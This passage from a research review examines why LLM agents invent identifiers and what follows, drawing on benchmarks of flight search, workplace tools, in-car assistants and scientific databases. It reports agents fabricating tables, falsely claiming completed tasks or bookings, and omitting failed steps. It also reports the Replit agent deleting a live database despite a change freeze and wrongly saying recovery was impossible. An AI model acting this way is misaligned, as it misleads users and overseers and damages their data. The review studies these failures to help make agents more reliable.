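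Measurements inside models contradict this last point. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer, and others came with a passage that didn't contain it. In a third set, the researchers removed a document needed for the answer, which resembles an agent's situation after a failed search.

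Just before each model wrote its first token, they subtracted its score for the most likely token that would begin a phrase such as "I don't know" from its score for the most likely token that would begin an answer. A margin above zero means the model leans towards answering. In pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin 81% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%, so the models have some information about whether they can answer. Yet 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin above zero, ranging from 11% to 41% across the models.

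Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. The components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the initial tendency to answer. When the researchers moderately amplified the abstaining components, the models answered fewer unanswerable questions (19.7% instead of 29.6%) but also declined more answerable ones (41.5% instead of 32.0%).

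The components' roles are less clear-cut than this description suggests. Removing those that favour answering switched about 32% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3% the other way, although it should have made models abstain more. The researchers infer that these components also help to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They also cite earlier work on circuits that recognise familiar entities and lead to false answers when they misfire.

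None of these tests involved a database or an identifier. A signal that a question has no answer might not distinguish SUP-TORAY-02 from a valid supplier code, especially if the model has a lot of other information about the supplier.

### A travel agent with and without its records

An agent can also produce a false identifier when the true one is in its input. In *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, Hoang (2026) studied both situations in a working system from AwardWise, where Hoang works. The company's agent finds flights that travellers can book with loyalty points.

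The study used saved results from real searches, a total of 9,809 records on 36 routes, so that every run could draw on the same data. In each scripted conversation, a user searches for flights and then asks follow-up questions such as "only afternoon departures". Hoang compared two versions of the agent:

- In the re-typing version, all the records enter the model's input. The model filters them itself and writes out the resulting table at every turn.
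- In the version that AwardWise uses, the records stay in the program's memory. The model receives the number of results and the search parameters, and translates each follow-up into filter settings. A program then selects the rows and sends them straight to the user's screen.

Gemini 2.5 Flash went through 24 conversations three times with each version, for a total of 339 scored turns per version. A turn counted as fully correct only if the table had the right number of rows and every value compared was right. The re-typing version was fully correct in 45.7% of turns, and the version with records kept outside the model was fully correct in 92.3%. Three other models showed the same difference.

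| Model | Model re-types the records | Records stay outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 92.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.4% | 67.0% |

Invented identifiers account for little of this gap. Hoang examined 99 failed turns by Gemini 2.5 Flash from a separate test of table size, and in 96 of them the rows were real but the selection was wrong. In one case the model listed only 55 of 74 flights, with no indication that the list was incomplete.

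Table size had a large effect on the re-typing version's accuracy. For six routes, Hoang gave the agent the first 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 rows of the same search result and asked the same question. The re-typing version got 83% of turns right with 5 rows and 6% with 100. The other version made no errors at any size.

#### Invented tables and garbled copies

To find fabrications, Hoang ran a kind of provenance check on the flight numbers in the re-typing version's tables. The check covered 1,306 turns in which Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a table. These turns came from runs before and after a series of repairs to the prompt and the test software.

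| Data the model had received | Turns | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| No flight records | 31 | Invented tables, usually of one or two rows |
| Cash fares, but not the loyalty-point flights requested | 5 | Invented tables of two rows |
| Flight records, in all other turns | 1,270 | Only delivered flight numbers in 1,245 turns, and some garbled ones in 25 |

All 36 invented tables appeared only where the requested table was missing. Hoang didn't withhold records at random, so this wasn't a controlled test. But the pattern matches the manufacturing experiment, where the model made up codes it had never received.

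In the 25 turns with garbled flight numbers, the correct numbers were in the model's input, so the cause was different. The model changed BR62 to BR68 in one itinerary, and in others it dropped or recombined the flights of a connecting journey. After the repairs, the model had records in 943 turns, and it garbled flight numbers in 25 of them (2.7%). These turns were concentrated in runs with large tables, and in one run the model garbled 24 of 103 rows, so the rate per turn is a poor estimate of the rate per flight number.

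#### A prompt that taught the model to invent

In all 31 turns without records, a preliminary check had confirmed that the user's request was complete, but the model then failed to call the search program. One cause was the production system's prompt, whose worked examples taught the model to answer instead of searching. In the re-typing version, the required output format was another cause, because the model sometimes filled it with a "searching..." message instead of making the call.

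In one such conversation, a user asked for flights from London to Rome. The search should have delivered 48 records but delivered none. When the user asked for flights under 10,800 points, the model listed BA234 for 10,000 points and VS123 for 9,500. Both look plausible, but neither was in the saved results, where all 27 matching flights cost 7,500 points. The model filtered and repeated the invented flights for the next five turns.

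| User's request | Rows in the correct table | Rows shown |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,800 points | 27 | 2 |
| Morning departures only | 19 | 2 |
| At least two seats | 17 | 2 |
| The cheapest | 1 | 1 |
| All the morning flights again | 19 | 2 |
| The three earliest of those | 3 | 2 |

BA234 was part of the conversation from the second request on, so a provenance check that included the model's own answers would accept it. In another conversation, the model invented two flights from New York to London for under 30,000 points. When the user raised the limit, it added three more to fill the wider range. In the version that kept records outside the model, a failed search produced an empty table, which a user can notice.

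Repairing the prompt and the software gave the model fewer occasions to invent flights by making failed searches less common, but it did not change how the model responded to a missing table. In the re-typing version, the share of search turns in which no search ran fell from 21.2% to 9.7%, and in the other version it fell from 5.2% to zero. Of the 31 turns in which the model had no records, 19 came after the repairs, and the model invented flights in those as well. Hoang's description of the fabrication as gone after the repair is therefore correct only for turns in which the model had records.

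The repairs didn't help with selecting and copying rows. On the 19 conversations that were identical before and after the repairs, the re-typing version went from getting 47.7% of turns correct to 41.7%, while the other version rose from 81.4% to 91.3%. Hoang had expected the re-typing version to gain about four points and has no explanation for the fall. Several repairs were made at once, so the effect of the prompt alone is unknown.

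A small pilot by Hoang suggests why worked examples can influence a model so strongly. Some conversations began with an example of a finished answer, a line announcing 40 flights followed by a table. In all five runs, the agent then did not base its next answer on the filter tool, although the prompt told it not to skip the tool. When the example showed a tool call instead, the agent used the tool in all five runs. The pilot covered one route and one model.

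#### How errors spread from turn to turn

The re-typing version works from its own earlier tables, so one mistake can lead to the next. The model wrote only 55 of the 74 flights, then had to pick out the afternoon departures from that shortened table. It returned 45 flights, when the correct answer had 11.

The re-typing version failed 71.9% of the time after a failed turn and 31.4% of the time after a correct one. Failures in the other version did not cluster this way. Table size probably explains part of the difference, since a large table makes several turns in a row harder. Hoang therefore also compared the rows of each wrong table with those of earlier tables. Of the 177 failures that could be compared, 53 (30%) were consistent with the model having filtered one of its own earlier tables. This is an upper limit, because Hoang counted ambiguous cases as inherited errors.

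Hoang also found no sign that failures build up faster over a conversation than independent errors would, but the test could hardly have detected such an effect. The re-typing version already failed in 56.9% of first scored turns, and at that rate independent errors alone would affect 81% of conversations by the second turn and 92% by the third. In a separate experiment that placed small, medium and large tables at different points in the conversation, Hoang found a strong effect of table size but detected no effect of position.

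#### Limits of the study

The results come from one company's system and one kind of record, flight itineraries with at most one stop. Hoang's employer operates the version that did better. The conversations follow scripts based on an expert's demonstrations, so they may differ from those of ordinary customers. Contracts with the data suppliers prevent the release of the flight records.

The scoring also deserves some caution. The correct answers came from the same filter program that AwardWise's version uses, so a fault in that program would count only against the re-typing version. In one group of conversations, the re-typing version was ahead at first, with 16 correct turns out of 27 against 14. Hoang investigated this surprising result and found three errors in the answer key. After the correction, the re-typing version had 12 correct turns out of 25 and the other version had all 25.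 The paper documents each change, but a result that favoured the company's product might not have prompted the same search for errors.

The two versions differ in who writes out the rows, and AwardWise's version also keeps the original records for later turns, so the overall gap combines both advantages. But re-typing alone is enough to make accuracy fall as tables grow, because this happened even on the first follow-up question, before the model had any earlier table to rely on.

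Newer models may copy much better than those in the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, made no errors on tables of up to 25 rows and got half its answers right with 198 rows, while GPT-4o-mini was failing at 10 rows. The census covered only Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is harder to predict whether newer models also invent fewer tables when a search fails.

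## How do ambiguous task definitions lead to invented identifiers?

An agent's task definition consists of the user's request, the developer's instructions and the format required for the answer. If these don't specify which record the user means, or whether the agent may answer "none", the model has to decide for itself and may make up an identifier. But models also invent identifiers when the request is clear. Requiring an answer may cause more invented identifiers than vague wording does, although the existing tests didn't vary the two separately.

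### Four gaps in a task definition

An employee of the online shop might tell its agent, "Give me the IDs of Ortiz's last three jacket orders." A colleague would probably understand this, but the request doesn't specify which record is meant, which type of identifier to return, which database to use, or what to do if there is no suitable answer.

The shop may have several customers called Ortiz. An agent that can search by name will find them all, and it can then choose one or ask. If it chooses wrongly, the identifier it uses is real but belongs to another customer. An agent that can't search by name may make up an account number instead.

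"IDs" is also unclear, since it could mean order numbers, payment references or parcel tracking numbers. The agent may pick the wrong type, or the system may not show the required type at all. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company that keeps its records in copies of products such as Salesforce, which stores customer data, and Gong, which records sales calls. An early test question linked calls to contacts through an internal record number. This worked in the stored data, but Gong gives call participants its own identifiers, and only their email addresses appear in both products. An agent looking for the internal number in Gong would not have found one to copy. The researchers now check every question for this problem.

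The shop may also keep an overnight copy of its database for reports, and a public vocabulary may have several releases. An evaluator can't tell whether an identifier is fabricated unless someone specifies the database. Gruenbaum and colleagues deal with this by fixing the state of their company's systems, which are empty on day 0, contain the full history on day 1 and have one more day of changes on day 2. Software recalculates the correct answers for each state.

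The last gap is that the task may not specify what to do when a requested record doesn't exist. If Ms Ortiz has bought only two jackets, the agent can't correctly list three jacket orders. It can return two, but if it takes "three" literally, it has to add an order without a jacket or make one up. A required field has the same effect. Some developers use software that blocks any token that would break the answer's format. If the format requires seven digits, the model can't write "none" or ask a question, so it can only write something that looks like an order number.

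### A vague task rewritten

This version of the request closes all four gaps:

> In the live orders database, find the orders from customer account 20417 (Elena Ortiz) that include at least one item in the category "jackets". Ignore cancelled orders. Return the seven-digit order numbers, not the payment references or tracking numbers. List at most three, newest first. If two orders have the same date, put the higher number first. If fewer than three match, list only those. If none match, say so. If the search fails, report the failure. If you can't tell which account or orders I mean, ask me.

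The answer format has to allow the same outcomes, or the last four sentences have no effect. The shop could accept any of these:

```
{"status": "found",         "orders": ["4829173", "4710358"]}
{"status": "none found",    "orders": []}
{"status": "search failed", "orders": []}
{"status": "question",      "orders": [], "text": "Which account?"}
```

The separate status for a failed search keeps an outage from looking like an empty result.

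Parts of the rewritten request follow Gruenbaum and colleagues' rules for questions that span several systems. Each question includes its own definitions and a rule for breaking ties. If the answer is still ambiguous, for example because two accounts tie for the largest volume of open sales, the researchers drop the question for that company. Two of the 12 questions are about something no system contains, such as a customer-satisfaction score, and the correct response is that the question can't be answered.

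This care makes the grading fair, but the task is still hard. Nine models answered 33 of the benchmark's questions three times each, and their accuracy ranged from 42.4% to 76.8%. These scores count every kind of wrong answer, so they don't measure how often a model invented something.

### Ambiguous tasks in workplace software

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) is the benchmark that comes closest to grading tasks by these gaps. It includes working replicas of Slack (messaging), Box (file storage), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar, with 224 tasks for agents that operate these services through code. After each run, software compares the database with its earlier state. The agent passes only if it has made all the required changes and no others.

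The request supplied the necessary identifiers in 77 tasks, and the agent had to find them in the other 147. The researchers also rated how ambiguous each request was about its exact target, with 101 tasks rated low, 103 medium and 20 high. To make a request more ambiguous, reviewers removed identifiers, added typing errors or added similar records to the database as distractors.

A request can leave out an identifier without being ambiguous. One task asks the agent to add a label to "the login issue that John Doe recently commented on". The agent has to look up the issue's identifier, but only one issue fits, and the researchers rated the ambiguity low. In a highly ambiguous Slack task about a potluck dinner, the user wants to correct an old message that "has wrong details" but doesn't say which ones are wrong.

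#### How often agents invented parameters

Pysklo and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash look for 31 types of error in 4,032 runs by nine models. One type is an invented parameter value, such as an identifier or timestamp that appears in neither the user's request nor the run's log. The published results combine this type with parameter misuse, which includes wrong data types and missing fields. At least one of the two occurred in 43.3% of runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 24.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 80.9% for Llama 4 Scout. The rate of invented identifiers could therefore be far below 43.3%.

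The paper doesn't break these errors down by ambiguity, so it doesn't show whether vaguer requests led to more invented identifiers. Even with such a breakdown, the effect of ambiguity would be hard to separate from other differences between services. Of the 60 calendar tasks, 47 had medium or high ambiguity, compared with 20 of the 57 in Linear, but calendar tasks also involve dates and free time slots. The error scheme also separates asserting an invented value from guessing without checking, and a made-up channel number could fall into either category, depending on how the judge read the agent's reasoning.

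Access to the relevant documentation raised agents' pass rate by 7.0 percentage points, although the documentation described each service's commands and did not list valid identifiers. Every category of error became less common. Hallucinations other than invented parameters fell by 21.2 points. Parameter errors fell by at most that much, but the rate at which agents recovered from them rose by 21.3 points.

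One pair of runs shows how this can happen even when the wording of the task stays the same. A user asked for a new Box hub (a shared collection of content) containing the evaluation files from a certain folder. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't find the commands for hubs, which Box had introduced in July 2025. It tried an older feature, received empty replies, and then reported that it had created the hub and added eight files, though no hub existed. With documentation, the same model completed the task.

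In another run, Gemini 3 Flash opened a Slack conversation and received its identifier, DUPUX56JRI2. Two steps later it used D01L06A7W3N, which did not exist. Clearer task wording could hardly have prevented this, because the correct identifier was already in the model's input.

At each step, the benchmark's instructions required an agent to run a command or declare the task complete, and it could declare completion only after finishing. The format had no separate option for asking a question or reporting that a record was missing. The error scheme also counted it as a refusal to do the task if an agent asked the user for an identifier it could look up. That rule is reasonable when the record exists, but it meant that the high-ambiguity tasks combined vague wording with pressure to act.

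### Questions that assume something exists

A request can be precise and still rest on a false assumption. For example, "Send me order 4999999" specifies a single order, but the shop may never have issued that number. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how models respond to such assumptions. They recombined parts of real names into 62,411 plausible-sounding terms and names, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Battle for Wagner", and kept only those with no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

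Some questions were about whether an invented thing existed, while others assumed that it did and were about what it meant, when it began or where it happened. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply declined to answer. Six open-weight models treated the invented thing as real in 16.2% of replies to the questions about existence and 33.4% of replies to the questions about meaning.

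The table shows results for a subset of about 1,000 invented terms and includes two newer models from Google. Each figure is the share of replies that answered as if the term were real.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
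| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |

The effect of assuming that something exists depends on what the question asks for. Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer false answers about dates and places than about existence, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did equally well on existence and dates. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about meaning are harder to decline because almost any plausible explanation can serve as an answer. An order number is a short, specific answer, like a date, so the high rates of false answers about meaning may overstate the rate in database queries.

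The existence questions can also be answered "no", while "What does it mean?" has no obvious answer that rejects the term. This may explain some of the difference in the table.

Models sometimes explained a similar real term in place of the invented one without mentioning the change. When asked about "deathinducing excitation", for example, a model might describe the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins. In a database, the equivalent would be returning a similar customer's record. Jung and Gonen also inspected 64 replies that declined to answer and found that 11 of them contained false information about something related.

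#### Made-up microbes with "NA" allowed

Telling models that they may reject a name doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) gave 57 models 200 made-up names of bacteria. Fifty were pairs of English words such as "Amber Field", and 50 were invented Latin names such as *Solispira lumina*. The other 100 combined a real genus or species name with an invented one, as in *Mycobacterium ferrum*. The models were told to rate how much was known about each species as limited, moderate or extensive, and to answer "NA" if the name wasn't real or they had no information.

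Of 11,399 responses, 3,835 (33.6%) gave a rating and so treated the species name as real. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, 2.5% for GPT-5 and 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. The average depends heavily on which models the researchers tested. These were released from 2023 to 2025, and many were small. The models worked from memory and only had to choose a rating, so the test doesn't measure how often they would make up an accession number for the same species.

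Münch and colleagues also compared three versions of the instructions. Only the shortest version lacked the sentence about answering "NA". Llama 3 8B accepted 98% of the names with the shortest version and 97.5% with the middle one, so permission to answer "NA" made almost no difference. The rate fell to 74% with the longest version, which also gave concrete criteria for each rating, such as fewer than ten scientific articles for "limited". For larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rates were 1.5%, 0.5% and 0%, which left little room for improvement. The three versions differed in length and detail as well as permission, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

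### Requests with a missing value

Other tests remove a value that the agent needs, but the agent doesn't always have to ask for it. The grading instructions in *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, distinguish between inventing a value and inferring it from context. If a user asks for the "top 5" results, the agent may set the limit to five. But it can't similarly infer a seven-digit order number from "Ortiz's jacket".

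*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tested models on 1,062 requests that each lacked one required value. A language model wrote them by removing a value from complete requests for which a suitable tool was available. For example, a request for a weather forecast might leave out the city. Each request came with four prepared responses: a tool call, a question to the user, a direct answer and a statement that the model couldn't help. The researchers recorded which response the tested model gave the highest probability. The correct response was always to ask the user.

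The table compares these results with 1,295 complete requests, where calling the tool was correct.

| Model | Called the tool with a value missing | Called the tool with all values present |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,009 of 1,062 (95%) | over 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 365 (34%) | 86% |
| xLAM 7B | 332 (31%) | 58% |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B, ordinary tool training | 738 (69%) | 97% |
| The same model after training on similar cases | 259 (24%) | 77% |

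Extra training cut the Minitron model's unjustified calls by almost two thirds, but the model also made fewer of the calls it should have made. Ross and colleagues count a tool call with a missing value as parameter hallucination. However, the models only chose between prepared responses and never wrote the missing value themselves. Only 534 of the benchmark's 3,652 questions required a database, so the results are better evidence of a general readiness to call tools than of how models handle identifiers. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

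#### An assistant in a car

Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), in *CAR-bench*, tested whole conversations with an in-car assistant. It had 58 tools for functions such as navigation, climate control and email, and a language model played the driver. In addition to 100 ordinary tasks, the benchmark has two sets that leave something out:

- In 90 tasks, the researchers removed a tool, one of its parameters or part of its result, which made the request impossible. The agent had to admit this.
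- In 50 tasks, the request was ambiguous. The agent had to resolve it from stored information, such as the driver's preferences, or ask the driver if that information didn't settle the matter.

In one of the impossible tasks, the driver wants to take the fastest route to Paris. The tool that changes the destination needs a route identifier, such as mun_par_123 for a route from Munich to Paris, but the route search returns only "unknown". A model could easily make up an identifier in this format, but the paper doesn't report how often any model did.

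The table gives the share of tasks completed correctly in a single attempt, followed by the share completed in all three attempts.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Impossible tasks | Ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% / 80% | 59% / 48% | 58% / 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74% / 61% | 74% / 57% | 56% / 42% |
| GPT-5 | 76% / 66% | 74% / 60% | 46% / 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% / 57% | 39% / 31% | 34% / 22% |

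All four models did worse on ambiguous tasks than on ordinary ones, but most of their mistakes were not inventions. Kirmayr and colleagues examined GPT-5's and GPT-4.1's failures on tasks that the models failed sometimes or always. In about 90% of GPT-5's failures on ambiguous tasks, the model acted on a guess or asked the driver before it had consulted the available information. Promptfoo's *Agent Missing-Tool Hallucination*, a summary of the benchmark's failures, describes an agent that was asked to "Turn on the fan", found no stored preference, and set the fan to level 1 without asking. Level 1 is a real setting, so this mistake is more like choosing the wrong customer than inventing one.

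Fabrication was common in the impossible tasks. In about 40% of the failures examined, GPT-4.1 claimed to have done something it had no means of doing. GPT-5 more often left out that it had been unable to carry out a step, such as a compulsory weather check, and did so in about 70% of its failures. Kirmayr and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards plausible answers, the same incentive Kalai and colleagues describe.

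### Vague wording or having to answer?

Several results are evidence against vague wording as the main cause. In the manufacturing experiment, the questions named the station clearly, and the model still invented a code for it. Born and colleagues' models invented a larger share of SNOMED CT codes when given the exact phrases to code than when they quoted the phrases themselves. The made-up bacteria had precise names, and the instructions explained what to do with an unknown one.

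A request can be clear to a person but still not give the agent the identifier it needs, as in the manufacturing experiment. Rewording those questions would not have helped unless it added the codes or the agent also gained a way to look them up. Vague wording has a similar effect when it omits a detail the agent needs for its search. In both cases the model lacks a value, and the pressure to answer may then determine whether it invents one.

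The evidence for that second step is weaker. In Born and colleagues' study, the end-to-end setting allowed zeros for uncertain codes and the mention setting didn't, yet Opus and Sonnet invented a larger share of codes in the end-to-end setting. Having to count character positions may have caused part of the difference. Permission to answer "NA" also had little effect on Llama 3 8B, so permission alone may not be enough.

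### An experiment to separate the two causes

Researchers could separate the effect of vague wording from the effect of not being allowed to abstain by varying the two independently, using the same model, tasks and database. Each task would have a vague version, which leaves the record, identifier type and database open, and a defined version, which specifies all three. Each version would appear once with a required identifier field and once with a format that also accepts "none found" or a question, making four conditions. Every run would start in a new conversation.

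The agent would need a search tool that can find the record from the defined wording. Without one, the defined tasks would be as unanswerable as those in the manufacturing experiment. Only half of the tasks should have a matching record in the database. The identifiers should be long and random, and researchers should search the log for each one the model writes. Because a defined request is usually longer, researchers should pad the vague version with irrelevant text to the same length.

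These made-up results show what three different explanations would predict for the share of runs with an invented identifier.

| Main cause | Vague, must answer | Defined, must answer | Vague, may abstain | Defined, may abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having to answer | 30% | 28% | 6% | 5% |
| Vague wording | 30% | 8% | 28% | 7% |
| Both together | 30% | 7% | 6% | 5% |

The effect of vague wording is the average difference between the vague and defined versions. In the first row, this is (2 + 1)/2, or 1.5 percentage points, while having to answer adds (24 + 23)/2, or 23.5 points. In the third row, vague wording adds 23 points when the model must answer but only 1 point when it may abstain, so neither factor does much harm alone. The averages for that row, 12 points for vague wording and 13 for having to answer, could be mistaken for the effects of two separate causes.

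Researchers should calculate the invention rate over all runs, because dividing the invented identifiers by all the identifiers the model wrote would leave out runs in which it abstained and distort the comparison. They should also report how often the model abstained when the record existed, since a model that always answers "none found" would have an invention rate of zero. They should count real but wrong identifiers separately, because vague wording may mainly increase those, as it seems to have done in the car.

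Assume that runs are independent and the significance level is 5%. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% then requires about 430 runs on each side of a comparison, or about 215 in each of the four conditions. Detecting a five-point difference between the effect of vague wording with permission to abstain and its effect without permission requires about four times as many runs.

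## What happens when an invented identifier is used?

An invented identifier can cause an error, a wrong answer or a lasting change to the data, depending on the database and on whether the agent is reading or writing. A read often returns nothing, and the agent may then report that no data exist when they do. In a 2026 test on live commercial data services, models gave users this kind of false report in 41% of cases. A write can store the invented identifier, so later lookups find it.

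### Reading with an invented identifier

Suppose an agent is helping Ms Ortiz, a customer of an online shop, and looks up an invented order number. If the order system returns "order not found", the agent has a reason to search her account instead. Many systems instead return an empty list with no error message. The invented number can also match another customer's order, and the agent may then describe Mr Lind's parcel to Ms Ortiz.

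An empty list is a correct result for a query on "Bonding-Station", but the agent makes a mistake when it interprets "no rows contain this string" as "the bonding station has no data". According to Chethan, the model in the manufacturing experiment interpreted its 27 empty results this way. A query that counts rows is even more misleading because it returns 0, which can sound like good news. For example, if a manager asks how many defects the bonding station had last week, the agent can answer "none".

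*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents react to such replies from working services. One service, which searches for people by job level, found 28,417 people with the value "vp" and a range of company sizes but none with "vice_president", although both replies had the standard success code. A bad value can also return too many results. When the researchers wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter.

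The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary tasks that required such values. When a tool's description gave only examples of the accepted values, the models chose a wrong value in all 88 attempts. After receiving the misleading results, they noticed the problem in 12% of cases and corrected it in none. In 41% of cases they told the user that something didn't exist, and in 12% they invented a figure.

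These values were category codes, not record identifiers, but an invented station code leads to a false answer in the same way. The researchers chose parameters whose accepted values the vendors had not fully published, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. Li and several colleagues also work for Monid, the company whose service connected the tests to the vendors.

#### When the tool reports an error

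Agents answer honestly much more often when the tool returns an error message. For *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as what the balance of a certain account was. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call a tool for each answer, and the tool always returned something unusable. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each answer was honest. Dishonest answers included made-up values and false excuses, such as a claim that the agent had no access to account balances.

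The main analysis covers 688 of the questions, 86 for each type of failure. With a prompt typical of working systems, none of the 172 answers given after the tool reported a server error or a timeout was dishonest. When the tool reported success but returned an empty result, 8.1% of answers were dishonest. The rate reached 45.3% when the tool replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", probably because the model then had something to put in the answer.

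The 8.1% is much lower than Li and colleagues' 41%, but the two studies count different things. An agent that says "the system returned no data for that account" is honest by Sethi and colleagues' rules. If the agent had made up the account number, that sentence would still describe the tool's reply accurately, but it would mislead the user by not disclosing that the number was a guess.

### Empty replies from scientific databases

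An agent can interpret an empty reply correctly only if it can tell whether the record is missing, the search had no matches, or the query failed. Scientific tools often don't indicate which of these happened. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited ToolUniverse, a software collection that connects agents to scientific databases. They looked for silent failures, in which a call appears to succeed but the reply lacks information and gives no sign of it. They confirmed 91 in 198 test cases across 15 databases and related resources.

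In ToolUniverse, a small program called a wrapper translates the agent's request for the database's programming interface (API). The reply returns through both, and either can drop information. Singh and colleagues traced 52 of the failures to an API and 25 to a wrapper. Most of these involved missing fields or limited search functions, but some made one situation look like another.

| Request | Actual situation | Reply | Conclusion the agent may draw |
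|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov | The trial exists but has no posted results | "Success" with empty outcomes, without the website's "No Results Posted" notice | The trial had no outcomes, or the query failed |
| Trials that broke FDAAA 801, a US law on reporting trials | The agent searched for "FDAAA 801 violations", but the correct search term was "FDAAA 801" | Empty | No trial broke the law |
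| Experiment E-MTAB-5214 in Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity | The website uses this identifier, but the API uses E-GTEX-8 | No match | The experiment doesn't exist |

In the last case, a genuine identifier looks like an invented one. Reactome, a database of biological pathways, has a similar mismatch. One of its services identifies humans by the number 9606, while another requires 48892.

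Four of the problems in the audit involved poor error handling or false reports of success, which can make a failed query look completed. Singh and colleagues also noticed that the agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as denied access, but often didn't mention that a result might be incomplete.

The audit doesn't measure how often silent failures happen. The researchers used another AI agent to look for likely faults in each database and then designed tests around them, so the figure of 91 out of 198 doesn't come from a random sample. The test cases also supplied the identifiers and other inputs the agent needed. The tests do show what these tools return to an agent, and an agent that invented an accession number would have to interpret the same ambiguous replies.

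### Writing an invented customer number

Suppose Ms Ortiz asks the shop to move order 4829173 from her account, number 20417, to her husband's. The agent doesn't look up his account and writes 73052, a number that no customer has:

```
UPDATE orders SET customer_id = 73052 WHERE order_id = 4829173;
```

The result depends mainly on whether the database has a foreign key, a rule that a value in one table must already exist in another. In the shop, this rule would require every customer number in the orders table to appear in the customers table. Some companies instead use an import program that adds missing customers automatically.

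| System | During the update | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Enforces a foreign key | The database finds no customer 73052 and returns an error | The order still belongs to account 20417 |
| Accepts any number | The database changes the order and reports success | The order appears in neither spouse's account |
| Adds missing customers | The program creates customer 73052 with no name, then changes the order | The order belongs to an empty account |

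Without a foreign key, the error may go unnoticed until someone runs a report that links orders to customers. The report omits this order, so the sales per customer add up to less than the shop's total sales. If the shop numbers its customers in sequence, it may eventually give 73052 to a new customer, who then finds Ms Ortiz's order in their own account.

The third system is the hardest to repair because the invented number now identifies a record, so it passes an existence check. If another agent later searches the customers table, 73052 will appear in a tool result, and the number will also pass a provenance check of that run. Only the log of the first run shows where the number came from.

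In Chethan's factory data, PostgreSQL foreign keys and software-generated identifiers kept the rate of broken references at 0%. But the simulator wrote those records, so this didn't test the foreign keys against identifiers guessed by a model.

A foreign key has two gaps. It accepts any existing customer number, including a stranger's. It also checks only the value that the update stores, and an invented number can instead appear in the condition that selects the row:

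```
UPDATE customers SET email = 'ortiz@example.com' WHERE customer_id = 73052;
```

With or without a foreign key, this command changes no rows and produces no error. The database reports zero updated rows, but an agent that overlooks this may tell Ms Ortiz that her new address is on file.

Everyday software often accepts whatever an agent enters. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was meant to book flights and add them to a calendar. The agent said it could see the reservation details, although it had not captured the page. It then created two real Google Calendar events with the reservation number HT001492 and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. The number may have come from an earlier page, so this isn't a clear case of an invented identifier. But the calendar stored the unsupported "confirmed"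 like any other text, and anyone who opens it later will see a completed booking.

### The Replit incident

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database during a software project by Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. The agent came from Replit, whose platform builds software from written requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent had told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it.

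When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked in response to empty queries. But a model's explanation of its earlier actions is generated text and weak evidence of their cause. In its own account, SaaStr also links the deletion to empty query results, and adds that the development and live versions of the application shared one database. Neither account explains why the queries came back empty, so there is no basis for attributing the deletion to an invented identifier. The Stack points out that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and questions whether a quickly built test project should be called "production".

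*AI goes rogue* (2025), a press report in the AI Incident Database, repeats Lemkin's claim that the agent also generated more than 4,000 fake users with fabricated data. Fortune and SaaStr describe the deletion without mentioning these users, so the evidence for them is weaker. If the claim is accurate, the fake users are more relevant to the problem of invented records than the deletion is. Once an agent has saved a fictional person, a lookup finds that person just as it finds the empty account 73052.

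Existence checks wouldn't prevent every mistaken deletion, because an agent can delete the wrong system using real identifiers. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent working for a developer named Grigorev erased a live website, including a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had kept the automation from correctly distinguishing the real parts of the system from duplicates it could delete. Grigorev eventually restored the data with help from Amazon's cloud support.

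### Access to other people's records

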